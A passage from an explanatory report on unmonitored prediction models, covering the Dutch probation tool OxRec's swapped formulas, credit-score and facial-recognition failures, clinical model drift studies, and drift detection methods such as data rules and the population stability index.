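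Fazel also argued that omitting severe mental illness hardly matters because at most 3% of comparable groups have it. If the inspectorate's simulation listed every possible combination, half of them would include severe mental illness, and the omission would affect the 21% figure much more than it would affect results for real clients. The score is still too low for clients who have the illness.

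The disagreement about old Swedish data is partly about what "revised" means. As Fazel says, the developers revised the tool for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal, but the revision only rescaled the output and did not change the Swedish weights.

### Seven years without a check

The inspectorate found no policy for validating or maintaining the tool. No person or committee was responsible for it, knowledge about algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, and advice on maintenance was ad hoc. The service had commissioned one validation before the launch and had no plans for another, although by 2025 it had seven years of its own records that it could have used to test or refit the tool.

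Its staff were badly placed to notice anything wrong because they often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend, so they had no outcomes to compare with the scores. One reason for introducing OxRec was to give them feedback on their own judgement, which they were told in a training podcast was about as reliable as tossing a coin. An officer who thought a prisoner more dangerous than the OxRec score indicated would have been right to suspect the software, but had been taught to doubt their own judgement.

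The software also displayed the score immediately before asking for the officer's conclusion, which agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. It is impossible to tell how often officers would have agreed with the tool if they hadn't seen its score first. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said the tool counted as much as their own assessment and could decide a doubtful case. Officers couldn't see the weights, so they couldn't tell which answers had produced a high score.

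The service received one outside warning, about a different problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score in OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for ethnicity and allows their use only under strict conditions, including continuous quality monitoring. The service concluded that there was no discrimination and took no further steps. Continuous monitoring would have given it a good chance of discovering the swapped formulas.

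The inspectors also examined three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and found no mistakes in the code. However, the software doesn't calculate the combined score that the manuals call for when staff use more than one of these tools. Only STATIC-99R had been tested on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002. Correct code therefore does little to show that the predictions still hold.

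The service also thought OxRec wasn't AI, because the tool doesn't keep learning while in use. The inspectorate disagrees and considers it a high-risk system that must meet most of the EU AI Act's requirements from August 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) points out that most machine learning systems now in use don't adapt after launch either. The paper sees more room for doubt about whether OxRec's method, Cox regression, counts as AI, because people choose the model's structure and the algorithm only estimates the weights. Whether OxRec counts as AI makes little difference to its upkeep, since a programmer can copy even a simple formula wrongly.

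### What happened to the people it scored

Nobody knows whether the wrong scores changed any sentences. The inspectorate didn't investigate how much the scores affected the service's advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It did find 97 published judgments that mention OxRec. All of them cite the prediction for reoffending of any kind, which had the larger errors. Only some Dutch judgments appear online, so the true number is higher.

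Officials have played down the likely harm. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, told Dutch television she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences because of the tool, but thought them very unlikely. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note written a week before publication, warned the state secretary of political attention because probation advice influences decisions on pre-trial detention and punishment. The two statements are compatible if the score rarely changed the advice, but nobody has measured how often it did.

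The government says nobody can measure how the faulty scores affected officers' advice. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament's written questions with the state secretary's answers, explains that advice always rests on human judgement, which can't be reconstructed afterwards. That is right for any single case, but the service could still learn a good deal about the whole group. The inspectorate says the service could have refitted OxRec with the data it had collected since 2018, so it must have kept many of the answers entered into the program. It could run them through the corrected version and count the clients whose category changes. It could also compare people whose faulty scores fell just below a category limit with people just above it. The two groups should be very similar, so if officers recommended stricter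 measures for those just above, the label probably influenced their advice.

The inspectors told the boards of the three organisations about the problems in July 2025, but the service did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have produced about 25,000 more scores in that time, the earlier ones with the formulas still swapped. Van Bruggen told parliament that stopping sooner would not have been responsible, because so many staff needed new working arrangements first. The inspectorate had said it was logical to repair the tool quickly or else suspend it, but acknowledged that it hadn't studied how a suspension would affect the service's work.

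Officers now assess the risk without OxRec and may, for example, have a colleague review their judgement. The service plans to bring the tool back once it has verified all the software and made the other improvements. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

### Equifax's three weeks of wrong credit scores

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell credit scores to lenders. From 17 March to 6 April 2022, a coding error on one of its older servers corrupted some of the inputs to the scoring models, such as the age of a person's oldest account. The models were unchanged and, as at Cloudflare, the fault was in the programs around them.

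The Wall Street Journal reported that August that lenders had received wrong scores for millions of people. Equifax replied that most scores hadn't moved, that fewer than 300,000 people had seen a change of 25 points or more, and that only a small number of them might have received a different credit decision. These scores run from 300 to 850, and a 25-point difference can change a borrower's interest rate. A Florida woman sued the company, alleging that her score had been 130 points too low and that a lender had refused her a car loan because of it.

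Equifax also said that the error hadn't affected people's credit reports. This made the error harder for applicants to notice. Someone who asked for a copy of their report after a refusal would have found nothing wrong in it, because the mistake was in what the software had calculated from the report.

In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty. Most of the findings were about people who had disputed errors in their files. The CFPB found that Equifax had ignored evidence they sent in and had let deleted errors return. It also found that flawed code had led to inaccurate credit scores. The penalty covers all of these findings, so it doesn't show how seriously the CFPB took the coding error. But the combination matters because complaints are one of the few ways a company can learn of a fault its own checks have missed.

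### Rite Aid and the false matches nobody counted

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers' faces on camera with images of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other offences, and alerted staff on their phones if it found a match. Staff might then follow or search the customer, order them to leave, or call the police.

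In a complaint published in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, including one that led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. The complaint lists failures before launch, including poor-quality images and no accuracy test. It also alleges that Rite Aid didn't regularly check the system's accuracy after launch, and had no working procedure for recording how often matches were false or what staff did in response.

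Over five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts for a single image, from more than 130 pharmacies in different parts of the country. One person could not have visited them all in that time, so many of the alerts must have been false. Even a simple daily list of the most frequently matched images would have revealed the problem.

Rite Aid's facial recognition system was probably inaccurate from the start, so this is another mixed case, in which a lack of monitoring kept a bad system in use for years. Because the company kept no accuracy figures, nobody can say whether the system got worse over time. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance but said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. It said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended before the FTC began to investigate. Because the parties settled,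 no court tested either account.

### A recovered car on the stolen list

Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each number plate into text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. Even a correct reading can produce a false alert if the list is out of date. In 2018, sheriff's deputies in California stopped Brian Hofer and his brother and held them at gunpoint after a reader flagged their rental car as stolen. According to the brothers' federal lawsuit, thieves had stolen the car earlier, but police had since recovered it and nobody had removed it from the list.

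Another Californian driver went through a similar stop, but the cause was different. In 2009 a plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit of Denise Green's plate, and officers made her kneel in handcuffs at gunpoint. In 2014 a federal appeals court noted that nobody had properly compared her plate with the photograph before the stop, and left a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful. A better model would have helped Green but not the Hofers, whose plate the reader got right. Checking the photograph wouldn't have helped the Hofers either, so the officers would have had to contact the force that made the entry.

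American law gives the police only a weak incentive to keep such lists current. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), which involved an ordinary database rather than a plate reader, officers arrested a man on a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. They searched him and found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the outdated entry resulted from isolated negligence. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that excluding such evidence would encourage the police to maintain their records. The majority said the result might differ if errors were routine, but a defendant who wants to use that exception needs to know how often the list is wrong, and the police may never have counted the errors.

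### How long each fault lasted

| Fault | Duration | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec's swapped formulas | 2018 to autumn 2025 | Government inspectors |
| Equifax's corrupted features | About three weeks in 2022 | Equifax |
| Rite Aid's uncounted false matches | Up to eight years, to 2020 | The FTC, after the system had stopped |
| The outdated entry for the rental car | From the car's recovery until at least the stop | The people whom police stopped |

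Four cases can't establish a pattern, but the differences make sense. Lenders are paying customers and often buy scores from all three bureaus for the same borrower, so they have a chance of spotting a sudden disagreement. Nobody else was calculating a second reoffending score for Dutch prisoners, and prisoners whose risk was underestimated had no reason to complain. A defence lawyer could in principle have used the published formula and the client's answers to check the percentage stated in the probation report, but would have needed a reason to doubt a government computer's arithmetic.

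### What an inspector can see

Inspectors can find faults that postmortems miss, because a postmortem is written only after somebody notices an incident. The Dutch inspectors started from a list of the algorithms that the probation service was using, and found a fault that had never caused a noticeable incident. They also reported details that companies tend to leave out, such as what the trainers told the staff and the fact that nobody was responsible for the tool. A large part of the FTC's complaint was that the company had never measured its error rate, which a company is also unlikely to admit in a published postmortem.

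Official accounts also have gaps. Regulators investigate whether a company broke the law, so the CFPB did not need to work out how many people lost a loan. When a case settles, no court tests the allegations. Inquiries can also take years. The order against Equifax came almost three years after the faults had ended, and the order against Rite Aid came more than three years after. Investigators also choose their targets. The Dutch inspectorate chose the probation service partly because of the earlier concerns about discrimination, and found the swapped formulas while reading the code.

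Most systems are never inspected like this. Device makers in the United States must report malfunctions, but no comparable report led the inspectors to OxRec. The inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms ran from January to October 2025 and covered one service. That service listed seven algorithms. The inspectors examined four closely and found faulty code in one of them. Four algorithms are far too small a sample to generalize to other public bodies, but there will be no better figure until someone reads their code too.

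## Studies of clinical prediction models in use

Hospitals are the best place to measure how models get worse over time, because they usually find out what happened to their patients and keep those outcomes in the same records as the models' inputs. Dutch probation officers, by contrast, often never learned whether the people they scored reoffended. With hospital records, researchers can run a model on ten years of stored data, or look up the scores it produced at the time, and see when it began to go wrong.

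Most of these studies report both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration can get worse while discrimination hardly changes, as happened with Michigan's infection score.

### Nine years of kidney injury predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models that estimate a hospital patient's risk of a sudden loss of kidney function. They fitted the models to 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, then tested them without updates on the next nine years of admissions. Every model maintained its discrimination, at roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but increasingly overestimated the risk.

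The main reason seems to be that kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter by the end. Patients were also getting older, and more of them had cancer or diabetes, which may have pushed the predictions up further.

The overestimates grew over the years for the regression models, but stayed small and stable for a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also found less drift in these two types of model when they predicted deaths within 30 days of admission. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance is changing quickly, not just once or twice a year.

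The researchers built these models for the study, so the results show how a model would perform over time if nobody maintained it, rather than how any hospital's model did perform. One advantage is that no doctor saw the predictions, so they can't have changed what happened to the patients.

A larger error developed in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, presumably because surgeons were operating on frailer patients and getting better results.

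Anyone still using the original score to compare hospitals in 2011 could have been badly misled. If a hospital's patients had an average predicted risk and 5% of them died, the hospital would have seemed safer than expected, even though its death rate was nearly twice the actual average.

### Two models during the pandemic

Within weeks, COVID-19 changed how hospitals worked, which let researchers see how a sudden shock affects models already in use. In the best-known case, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The alerts came from a model made by Epic, an electronic record vendor. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one counted per patient per day.

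On an average day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of the hospitals' 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after the first case, the daily number of patients had fallen 35% to 6,634, but the number who set off an alert had risen 43% to 1,363 (21% of patients).

Part of the rise in the percentage came from healthier patients staying away because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%, with no extra alerts. But it would not explain the 410 additional alerts a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of those alerts may have been right. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious in their letter, but the alert count did not measure accuracy and is weak evidence of how many were false. It is good evidence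 that an unchanged model can suddenly create much more work for nurses.

The pandemic led a model at the University of Pennsylvania to flag too few people. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied a model that estimates cancer outpatients' risk of dying within 180 days. Since January 2019, it had prompted doctors to consider discussing wishes for future care with patients whose risk was 10% or more. The researchers had scores for 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics, and compared the period before March 2020 with June to December 2020.

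Among patients who died within 180 days, the share the model had flagged (its sensitivity) fell from 58.8% to 42.3%, so 16 or 17 more of every 100 such patients went without a prompt. These figures use each patient's first appointment in each period. With a randomly chosen appointment, sensitivity fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

The patients were having fewer blood tests, but they don't seem to have become healthier, since their ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar. The share of appointments with no recent laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the average predicted risk at those appointments was 1.5%, compared with 14.0% at the others. A low prediction normally makes sense when tests are missing, because a patient whose doctor orders none is probably fairly healthy. In 2020 a test could also be missing because the patient was afraid to come in.

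The version published that November, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Many patients can still lose their prompts, because the prompt depends on one threshold. If their scores fall from 11% to 9%, the prompts stop even though the ranking has hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only discrimination could easily have missed the problem. Scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020, presumably as routine care resumed.

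### Did the veterans' risk score decay?

The largest recent study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), tested a score that the VA calculates every week for more than five million veterans. The score ranks patients by percentile according to their estimated chance of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Several VA offices treat patients in the top tenth as high-risk. The study used 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans.

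The scores for 2016 and 2018 did not differ significantly. By the end of 2020, however, only 14.3% of high-risk patients went on to die or enter hospital, compared with 18.3% in 2016. The number of false positives (high-risk patients who did neither) had risen by an estimated 18,288.

Despite this apparent decay, the model was sorting patients about as well as before. In the 2016 data, 3.76% of all patients died or were hospitalized, and patients in the high-risk group were 4.8 times as likely as the average patient to do so. In 2020 the overall figure was 2.97%, and the high-risk group was again 4.8 times as likely. The top tenth is always the same size, so it must contain more false positives in a year with fewer deaths and admissions. Some of the false positives in 2020 may also have been veterans who needed hospital care but avoided it because of the pandemic.

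Kolla and colleagues name the falling event rate as one of two causes of the drift. The other is a shift in the model's inputs, such as fewer visits in person and more by telephone or video. When they retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, the drift was no smaller, as one would expect if the event rate had caused most of it. Recalibration would not have helped either, because rescaling the probabilities leaves every patient's percentile unchanged.

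The individual probabilities did become less reliable for patients at the highest risk, which matters to a doctor looking at one patient's number. The VA started using this version in January 2019, but the researchers recalculated all the scores from stored data with the original formula. Their results therefore can't show whether the live system had other problems, such as a late or broken data feed like the one that weakened Michigan's infection score.

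### Record systems, codes and doctors' habits

Hospitals change their software and paperwork much more often than they face a pandemic. One of the clearest examples is the intensive-care model that lost accuracy after the hospital replaced its data software, CareVue, with a product called MetaVision. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) date the change to 2008 in *Evaluating Model Performance*. Researchers later adjusted the inputs so that a model could work with data from both products.

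New diagnostic codes can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims for more than 18 million American adults around the time the country switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common. In an earlier case, new American codes and payment rules for sepsis almost immediately led to a 2.8-fold rise in recorded severe sepsis, while the recorded death rate fell. Hospitals had presumably begun to record milder cases. A model that predicted deaths from sepsis would then have seemed to overestimate the risk, even if doctors were treating the same patients in the same way.

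Many models depend on what doctors do as well as on how ill the patient is. Finlayson and colleagues mention research in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a model's prediction than the result. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a commercial sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. A model like this can become less accurate when doctors change their habits, for example if a hospital starts to order a certain test for everyone on admission.

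Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, looked for this kind of change in four systems that a large healthcare organisation used in routine care over 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models, inputs or thresholds during that time. The table shows discrimination and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

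| What the system predicts | Discrimination in validation | First six months | Later | Slope in validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

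Calibration usually worsened before discrimination did. For the intensive-care and sepsis models, discrimination had barely changed after six months, but the calibration slope had already dropped by 0.13. Poor calibration in these two systems was most closely associated with missing inputs, including recent vital signs, laboratory results that hadn't come back yet and forms that staff hadn't finished. It had almost no association with changes in patient demographics. Hospitals can count missing inputs immediately, but labels in the four systems took between a day and eight weeks to arrive.

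Kopanitsa excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so the study describes only what happens when nobody updates a model. The slope had already fallen by 0.08 on average in the first three months, so part of the gap may be training-serving skew that existed from the first day. The paper doesn't identify which changes in software or working practice made the inputs go missing, so it can't show how a particular new record system or laboratory test affects a live model.

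*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that discrimination in a model that predicts death after surgery was significantly, but only modestly, lower in live use than in the original tests. The original data covered both inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients having minor surgery are easy to rank as low-risk, so leaving them out would lower discrimination even if the model had not deteriorated.

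### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

All these measurements compare predictions with outcomes, which is a problem if the predictions changed the outcomes. If a nurse reads a warning, treats the patient and prevents the event, the record shows a high-risk prediction and no event. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating the T-MACS model, warns that using the model can reduce its measured performance by changing both the mix of patients and the link between inputs and outcomes.

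The table below shows how this works for 100 patients whom a model flagged. The starting figure of 15 events is close to that of a real sepsis model that raised about six false alerts for every true one (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The other figures are invented.

| Per 100 flagged patients | Staff ignore the warnings | Staff prevent a third of events | Staff prevent two thirds | Staff ignore the warnings, but the risk has really fallen |
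|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events if nobody acts | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Events prevented | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Events in the records | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Apparent false alarms | 85 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Risk that a retrained model would give them | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Nobody can tell from predictions and outcomes alone whether staff prevented a third of the events or the underlying risk fell by a third, because the records would be identical. In the first case the model is as accurate as ever and is helping to prevent harm, while in the second it has drifted and needs recalibrating.

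Retraining a model on records from patients it helped protect can make it underestimate risk. Suppose 15 of every 100 patients in a group would have an event without extra precautions, and staff who respond to the model's alerts prevent two thirds of these events. A model retrained on the resulting records gives similar patients a risk of 5%. If the alert threshold is 8%, the alert no longer goes off, staff stop taking the extra precautions, and all 15 events happen in the next 100 patients. The next retraining will include those events and raise the predicted risk again, but only after the patients have been harmed.

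The size of this effect in practice is hard to determine. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where a sepsis alert was in place. If the alerts caused all of that difference, they would noticeably distort any later test of a model that predicts deaths. But according to the 2021 count of sepsis alerts, such systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably.

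The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. One of Kopanitsa's systems predicts transfer to intensive care, and ward staff review the patients it flags. If staff transfer a patient because of a high score, the prediction appears correct in the records even if the patient would have recovered on the ward.

Several remedies are possible, though each has a cost:

- **Withhold some warnings at random.** Outcomes in patients whose scores nobody sees show the model's real accuracy. But distinguishing a true risk of 15% from one of 10% takes about 360 flagged patients by the usual statistical standards. If warnings prevent a third of the events, about 18 of those patients would suffer something that staff could have prevented.
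- **Include the treatment in the model.** Developers can record what staff did and estimate the risk each patient would have faced without it. This works only if the records capture why staff treated some patients and not others, which they often don't.
- **Run the model silently first.** Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for a model that is new to a hospital. It gives a clean baseline, but the baseline gets older every year that the model is in use.
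- **Judge predictions by what came before the response.** The Michigan evaluation used only data from before tests and treatment. This stops a model from getting credit for doctors' suspicions, but doesn't recover the events that staff prevented.

Withholding warnings is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether they help. Once there is good evidence that they do, a hospital would probably have to rely on the treatment records and checks of the inputs. The next section describes how automatic drift detectors for such checks performed in tests on hospital data.

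The same problem affects some of the evidence for decay. Kopanitsa's live systems increasingly overestimated risk, as one would expect if staff were responding well to them. The missing inputs suggest real decay, but the study didn't measure how much the staff's response contributed. The kidney injury study doesn't have this problem because its models never influenced care, and it also found that calibration declined while discrimination remained stable.

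### Looking for patients whom decay has harmed

None of these studies shows that a decaying model injured anyone. Kopanitsa studied the models' performance, not patients' health. Parikh and colleagues counted the dying patients whom the model hadn't flagged, but not how many of them missed a conversation they would have wanted. Doctors can start one without a prompt, so some of these patients may still have had one. Neither account of Michigan's sepsis alert covers whether patients did better or worse after the hospital switched it off.

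Kolla and colleagues examined how the VA used its score. One quality measure is the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who had a visit, the proportion of false positives (patients who did not die or enter hospital within 90 days) rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. A manager who looked only at the share who had a visit would have missed this change. That could lead to worse care, although patients counted as false positives can still benefit from palliative care.

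Staff may also prevent a model's error from harming a patient. A doctor may notice the symptoms without an alert, or ignore a false one. According to *From model failure to system harm*, harm can come from the volume of alerts as well as from any single mistake, because staff respond to fewer alerts as they become more frequent. If a nurse overlooked a correct alert after 20 false ones, any resulting harm would probably be recorded as human error. The paper adds that records of software updates are incompletely linked to reports of harm. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell which version of a model was running when a patient was harmed.

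Even with perfect records, harm is hard to detect because a study needs so many patients. Suppose 16% of sepsis patients die without an alert and 13% die with one, roughly the difference in the pooled studies. If the alert loses a quarter of its benefit through decay, deaths rise to 13.75%. To detect that reliably, a study would need about 32,000 sepsis patients before the decay and as many after it. The sepsis study behind the table of flagged patients had 1,049 cases among 31,951 hospital stays, so a study of that size that found no increase in deaths would provide little reassurance. A single hospital could have several additional deaths a year because of the decay without ever being able to prove it.

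The VA treats enough patients for such a study, but researchers would need a way to separate the effect of the model's decay from the effects of the many other changes in 2020. A better study would compare hospitals that use the same model but adopt a new record system or laboratory test on different dates. If deaths rose at each hospital soon after its change, and only where staff relied on the model, decay would be the most likely explanation.

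## Experiments on model decay and on the tools that detect it

The kidney injury study tested seven models on stored records from one hospital system. Researchers can use the same method to compare many more models, in medicine and other fields. They can also alter the data to test whether a monitoring tool detects the change.

### Does nearly every model decay?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four common types of model on each of 32 sets of dated records, which gave 128 pairs of model type and dataset. The records covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. In each simulated launch, they trained a model on one year of records and then tested its predictions for a randomly chosen later date. They divided its squared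 error on that date by the value at launch, so a ratio of 2 means that the squared error had doubled.

The paper reports decay in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year and then broke down. On the same weather data, a neural network broke down while a simple regression stayed accurate for years. In some pairs the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a monitor that tracks only the typical error would miss the decay.

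The 91% figure can't be used to estimate how many deployed models go bad. The paper gives no rule for how much the error had to grow before a model-dataset pair counted as decayed. Airports and shares supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and share prices rise and fall together, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. Vela and colleagues also left out data with abrupt changes, which makes the result more striking but means the experiment didn't test the effects of broken data feeds or new record systems.

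A random forest also can't predict a share price above the highest one in its training data, because it predicts by averaging outcomes from that data. If the share keeps rising past that price, the forest's predictions will be too low. Predicting the daily percentage change instead would largely avoid this problem.

Vela and colleagues conclude that aging is separate from drift, because errors grew even where the data looked stable. But they called data "stable" when the outcome had no abrupt changes, so the relationship between inputs and outcome may still have shifted. Their comparison of two models on the same weather data is more convincing, and shows that the choice of model matters as well as the data.

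In the benchmark paper *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained each model on all data up to a certain period and tested it on every later one. One task was to classify students in American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, scored about 93% within the training period and lost about 14 points on later years. The simplest network scored 69% and lost only 7 points. Among models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, the best at launch also decayed fastest.

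Holzinger and Colletti therefore advise developers to consider how long a model will run between retrainings, as well as how accurate it is at launch. This is sensible, but the convolutional networks still averaged 79% on later years, against 62% for the simplest network. They lost their lead only on the most distant years, so a team that retrains fairly regularly should probably still choose a convolutional network, even though it decays faster.

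On a third task, sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points. All of them were built on a language model that had already learned the vocabulary of later papers. A developer in 2005 wouldn't have had that language model, so the experiment probably understates how much a model from that time would have decayed.

A falling score can also mean that the newer cases are harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures can't distinguish harder cases from a model's failure to adapt. One check is to train a fresh model on the new period. If it does no better than the old one, retraining won't help. Averages can hide decay in a small group, so *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) examined 1,010 prediction tasks for yearly shifts within subgroups as well as in the whole insured population.

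### Rules for incoming data

The simplest monitoring tool is a list of rules that a program applies to each batch of data before the model uses it:

1. The file has the expected columns, and no more of them than the model can accept.
2. Every value is possible. A body temperature of 98 fails if the column is in Celsius.
3. The share of missing or zero values is close to its usual level.
4. The newest record is recent enough.

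If a batch fails, the program rejects it, keeps the last good batch and alerts someone. A limit on the number of features would have stopped the Cloudflare feature file before it reached the network. Rules like these need no labels, work before the model makes a prediction, and usually show which column is at fault.

Rules for checking data catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. For example, if a laboratory adopts a more sensitive test, every result can be within the permitted range and still mean something different from before. To find changes that no rule covers, engineers compare the new data as a whole with the old.

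### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

A common measure for a single feature is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide the feature into bands, find the share of cases in each band in both periods, and add up this quantity over the bands:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here is the calculation for a hospital whose patients have become older:

| Age band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
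|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 40 to 64 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 50% | +0.20 | +0.511 | 0.102 |
| Total | | | | | 0.19 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a large change, so a PSI of 0.19 should be investigated. The PSI doesn't measure whether the model has got worse. Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of the youngest patients, 4% of the middle band and 10% of the oldest. The shift in patients' ages then raises its overall error rate from 5.4% to 6.8%. If the model is instead wrong for 5% of patients in every band, the same shift leaves the overall rate at 5%.

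The index also has the same value when a shift is reversed. If the hospital's patients had become younger, moving from the new age shares back to the old ones, the PSI would still be 0.19, but the error rate would have fallen from 6.8% to 5.4%. If the ages stay the same while a new treatment changes who falls ill, the PSI is zero however bad the predictions become.

Small samples produce a high PSI by chance. With ten bands and 100 patients in each period, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. Engineers also can't calculate the index for something the hospital doesn't record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease and ends up mostly in hospitals with poorer imaging. If nobody records the quality of the equipment, that shift is hard to find.

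An X-ray has no bands to count, so researchers use a more general two-sample test, usually maximum mean discrepancy. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers. The test then measures how similar images are within the old group, within the new group and between the two. If images from different groups are less alike than images from the same group, the data has probably changed. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, a program shuffles all the images together, splits them at random into two groups and measures again, perhaps a thousand times. If almost none of the random splits gives a difference as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

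### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. They compared recent images, and the outputs of a model that detects 14 conditions, with earlier ones. This comparison detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. The model's ranking accuracy, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed.

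Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should therefore monitor inputs as well as accuracy. However, COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 conditions, so the steady accuracy shows only that the model remained about as good at its original task, not how it handled a disease it had no label for. Radiologists had already noticed the change in the images, so they would have learned little from the alarm in this case.

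The researchers then changed the mix of patients. The test detected the change when additional patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the newer sample, but additional patients over 65 had to make up 30%. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, which is worrying for a hospital that wants equal warning about all its patients. Sample size also mattered. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected an addition of 40% male patients, but with 500 it never did. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, while a small one might need months.

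Input monitoring can still be useful when a hospital has labels, because staff often check the model on only a sample of patients. Kore and colleagues describe how such a sample can go out of date. In a simpler, invented example, a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, 90% of patients are men, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month. They correctly find an error rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women and staff don't change the sample, they will still find 9.2%, but the true rate will be 18.8%.

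### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and its monitor compared the model's outputs on earlier and newer patients.

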